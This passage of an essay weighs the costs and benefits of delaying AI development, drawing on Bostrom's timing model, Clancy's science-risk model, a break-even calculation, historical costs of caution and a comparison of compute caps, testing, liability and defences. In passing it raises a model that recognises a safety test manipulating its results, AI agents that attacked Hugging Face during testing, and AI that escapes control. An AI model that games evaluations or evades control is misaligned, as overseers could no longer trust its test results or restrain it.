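These waiting times reflect only the interests of people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would replace the yearly death rate of 2.5% with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance were 0.1%, and safety research cut a 20% AI risk by 10% a year, the best wait would be about 29 years instead of eight months. Whose interests count affects the result more than any other assumption in the model. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could be rational to take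 even from humanity's point of view, and that people who care only about their own survival would accept more.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly a case for rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. Another critic, discussing the paper on LessWrong, expected people to quote its calculation in support of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and he left the interests of future generations for later work.

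In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom would develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. An early pause comes out better in Gan's calculations because he assumes no such speed-up in learning. Bostrom also assumes that the danger comes when the system is deployed. If a finished system can cause a catastrophe before then, pausing at that stage is much less safe.

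### When faster science is worth the danger

Advances in biology may soon enable many more people to engineer pandemic viruses. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asked whether the benefits of science are worth bringing that danger closer. In his model, pausing science for a year would postpone the danger by a year, but people would permanently lose a quarter of that year's growth from new technology and about seven months of progress in health.

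If extinction is impossible, he finds that the pause is worthwhile only if the new viruses would add more than 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points to each person's yearly chance of dying, which is somewhat more than covid-19 added in 2021. He compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament that included superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on the risks in question. The superforecasters' answers implied an increase of about 0.002 points and the experts' about 0.04, so continuing would be better than pausing by either group's forecast.

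The possibility of extinction can make a pause better than faster science. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly chance of about one in 4,400 that an engineered virus would end humanity, about 140 times the superforecasters' figure. On the experts' numbers, a pause is better if humanity's long-run future is worth more than 95 to 470 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' numbers, that future would have to be worth at least 19,000 years. Someone who values it at 5,000 years would therefore choose between a pause and faster science according to whether they trust the experts or the superforecasters. Nobody can check either forecast against a record of past human extinctions.

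### A break-even case

A simple calculation shows what these models have in common. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if development continues now, and let V be the value of AI if all goes well. A catastrophe is worth nothing. A year's delay loses a fraction b of V but reduces the chance of catastrophe by d. Continuing is worth (1 − p)V and delaying is worth (1 − p + d)(1 − b)V, so delay is better if

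d > (1 − p) × b / (1 − b)

When p and b are both small, this means a delay that loses b% of the value at stake must reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than about b percentage points to be worthwhile. Waiting a year loses about 0.1% of the value for someone who cares equally about every year of a 1,000-year future, and about 3% for someone who discounts a permanent stream of benefits at 3% a year. The table compares the reduction in risk each of them would require with the reduction a year of safety research would achieve if it removed a tenth of the risk.

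| Chance of catastrophe now | Reduction achieved in a year | Reduction needed if b = 0.1% | Reduction needed if b = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.09 points | 2.8 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 0.05 points | 1.5 points |

At a 10% risk, the two people would disagree about the delay even though they agreed about the danger and how much the research would achieve. At 50%, both would want to wait. At 1%, one would be almost indifferent and the other would clearly continue.

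The largest uncertainty in the calculation is d. The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the answer. People would still benefit from existing AI during the delay, which reduces b. Other dangers might kill people while they waited, or a less careful rival might take the lead, in which case the delay could increase the risk. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause might become permanent. A 2% chance of that would add about two points to b, far more than the loss from a single year's delay for someone who takes a long view.

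### Who loses most by waiting

People who are old or ill lose most from a delay. Under Bostrom's assumptions of a 50% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, a person with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait almost 13 years. Some grandparents would accept a longer wait for their grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom points out that young people also care about older relatives.

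Poor people may also reasonably accept more risk in return for growth. In Jones's first model, with risk aversion of 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice as much only 0.8%. The executives and officials who decide the pace of AI are mostly rich, so by this reasoning they should be more cautious than the people they decide for.

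The people who most need AI's benefits may get them last. Clancy estimates that a new technology takes about 54 years to spread from the leading scientific countries to the average person in the world. If AI spread that slowly, even a faster launch would bring the benefits too late for many of the old and poor people whose interests seem to justify it, but they would be exposed to a global catastrophe immediately.

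### What caution has cost in the past

Germany closed almost half of its nuclear power plants soon after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan and decided to close the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly records from power plants to estimate what would have happened if the nuclear plants had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power, at an estimated social cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated a social cost of about $12 billion a year and 1,100 extra deaths a year.

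Japan also shut down its reactors, and importing fuel to replace them raised electricity prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 additional deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014.

Waiting for safer technology can do similar harm. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not save lives in any of the scenarios they modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. This was partly because they expected automated cars to improve faster once they were on the road.

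These studies are good evidence that caution can kill people, but they mostly compare average harms. Engineers have decades of records on reactors, and car crashes happen every day, so the risks of both can be estimated. The German figures allow a rough test of the phase-out. If a severe accident would cost €500 billion, closing the plants is worth its cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year only if it reduces the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points. Jarvis and his co-authors conclude that a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger considerably to think the closures worthwhile. Nobody can make the same test for a catastrophe that has never happened, because there is no record from which to estimate its probability.

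The RAND comparison also mainly covers crashes that happen separately. If millions of self-driving cars ran the same software, a faulty update or a hacker could make many of them crash on the same day. Allowing the cars early could therefore save lives in most years while making a very large loss more likely. Staggering updates would address that danger without keeping the cars off the road.

Delay has also saved people. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. More than 10,000 children in other countries were born with severe deformities after their mothers took it. Historians know the scale of the harm only because other countries approved the drug, and a global catastrophe would leave no unaffected population for a similar comparison.

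### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread gradually even without new limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Methods may improve quickly, but companies and professions take years to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electricity for almost 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

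They also think that strong speed limits already exist wherever mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals have good reason to be careful. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Use was light even where mistakes matter less. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

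Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to drastic limits on development. Resilience here means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. They think that limits designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. But slow adoption also weakens the case against a pause. If companies need ten years to make good use of the models they already have, they would lose little at first from a year without better ones.

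Writers at the AI Futures Project replied in 2025 that individuals often adopt AI well before their institutions do, and that many doctors and lawyers already used chatbots at work. The figures from August 2024 are too old to show how people use the much more capable models of 2026. A shortage of computing may also be limiting use, since Anthropic reported this year that demand for its computing had historically exceeded supply.

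A more serious objection is that some dangers don't depend on widespread adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A criminal can also use a model without redesigning a factory or getting regulatory approval. So businesses may take decades to benefit from AI, while a few reckless developers or attackers could create the danger much sooner.

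### Whether customers have to lose

A limit on development need not reduce the use of existing AI, because companies can move chips from training new models to serving customers. Gan describes a scenario in which a company at full speed uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If a government limited the capability share to 25%, the company could raise the safety share to 15% and the customer share to 60%, a third more than before. Customers would wait about four months longer for the final model.

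This works only if customers can use the freed chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", but the company also warns that some of its infrastructure might be poorly suited to other purposes. In his own calculations, the compute taken from capability research goes to safety. Customers keep their 45% until development ends, and their loss is that better models and the remaining freed compute reach them later than they otherwise would.

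A company could also do more safety research by serving customers less, without delaying any new model. Gan finds that if customers gave up services worth about two months of normal use, mostly near the start, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 51%. If the chance started at 25%, it would fall to 14%. Both results depend on his assumed rate of learning about safety.

Whether taking compute from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on how much compute customers would get when development ends. If they would get more than about 63.5% of the total, they lose a lot when that moment is delayed, and it is better to take the compute from them now. Below that share, slowing capability research is at least part of the solution with the smallest loss. The present division of compute also matters. One leading company's accounts for 2026 show that at least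 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan calculates that when research takes that much, slowing it causes the smaller loss even if customers could use every chip it releases.

### Narrower measures

Governments can also target particular dangers and leave most development alone. Safety tests, liability for harm and defences against misuse interfere less with useful AI than a broad cap, but each leaves some dangers in place.

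| Measure | Benefits it leaves in place | Dangers it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Existing models and new ones below the cap | Existing models and better methods that need less compute |
| Safety tests before release | Models that pass, after a delay | Faults the tests miss and accidents during development |
| Liability for harm | Products that companies expect to be safe | Losses larger than a company can pay |
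| Defences against misuse | All uses of AI | Attacks nobody prepared for and AI that escapes control |

Testing can shorten a delay as well as lengthen it, because a developer can release a model early if it does well on the tests. Bostrom simulated decisions based on repeated tests that could identify a terrible system but could not tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing doubled the average pause from 1.5 years to three and reduced the chance of catastrophe from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 while the risk rose slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People were better off in both cases. He assumed that models would not manipulate the results, but a model that recognises a test could do so.

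Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does, which gives careless companies a reason to slow down while letting careful ones continue. It works well for ordinary accidents but badly for tail risk. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, and even a smaller one could cause more damage than the company could pay for. A company worth $500 billion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for only a twentieth of it, so liability gives it little reason to prevent the rest. Governments could require insurance, but insurers couldn't cover a loss that large either.

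Defences interfere least with useful AI. Stockpiles of protective equipment would help against an engineered virus, whether or not its designer used AI, and against a natural one. The burden of defences falls mainly on taxpayers and on companies that have to improve their security, rather than on patients waiting for a cure. But attackers may target whatever defenders have neglected, and protections designed against people work less well against an AI system that pursues its own goals.
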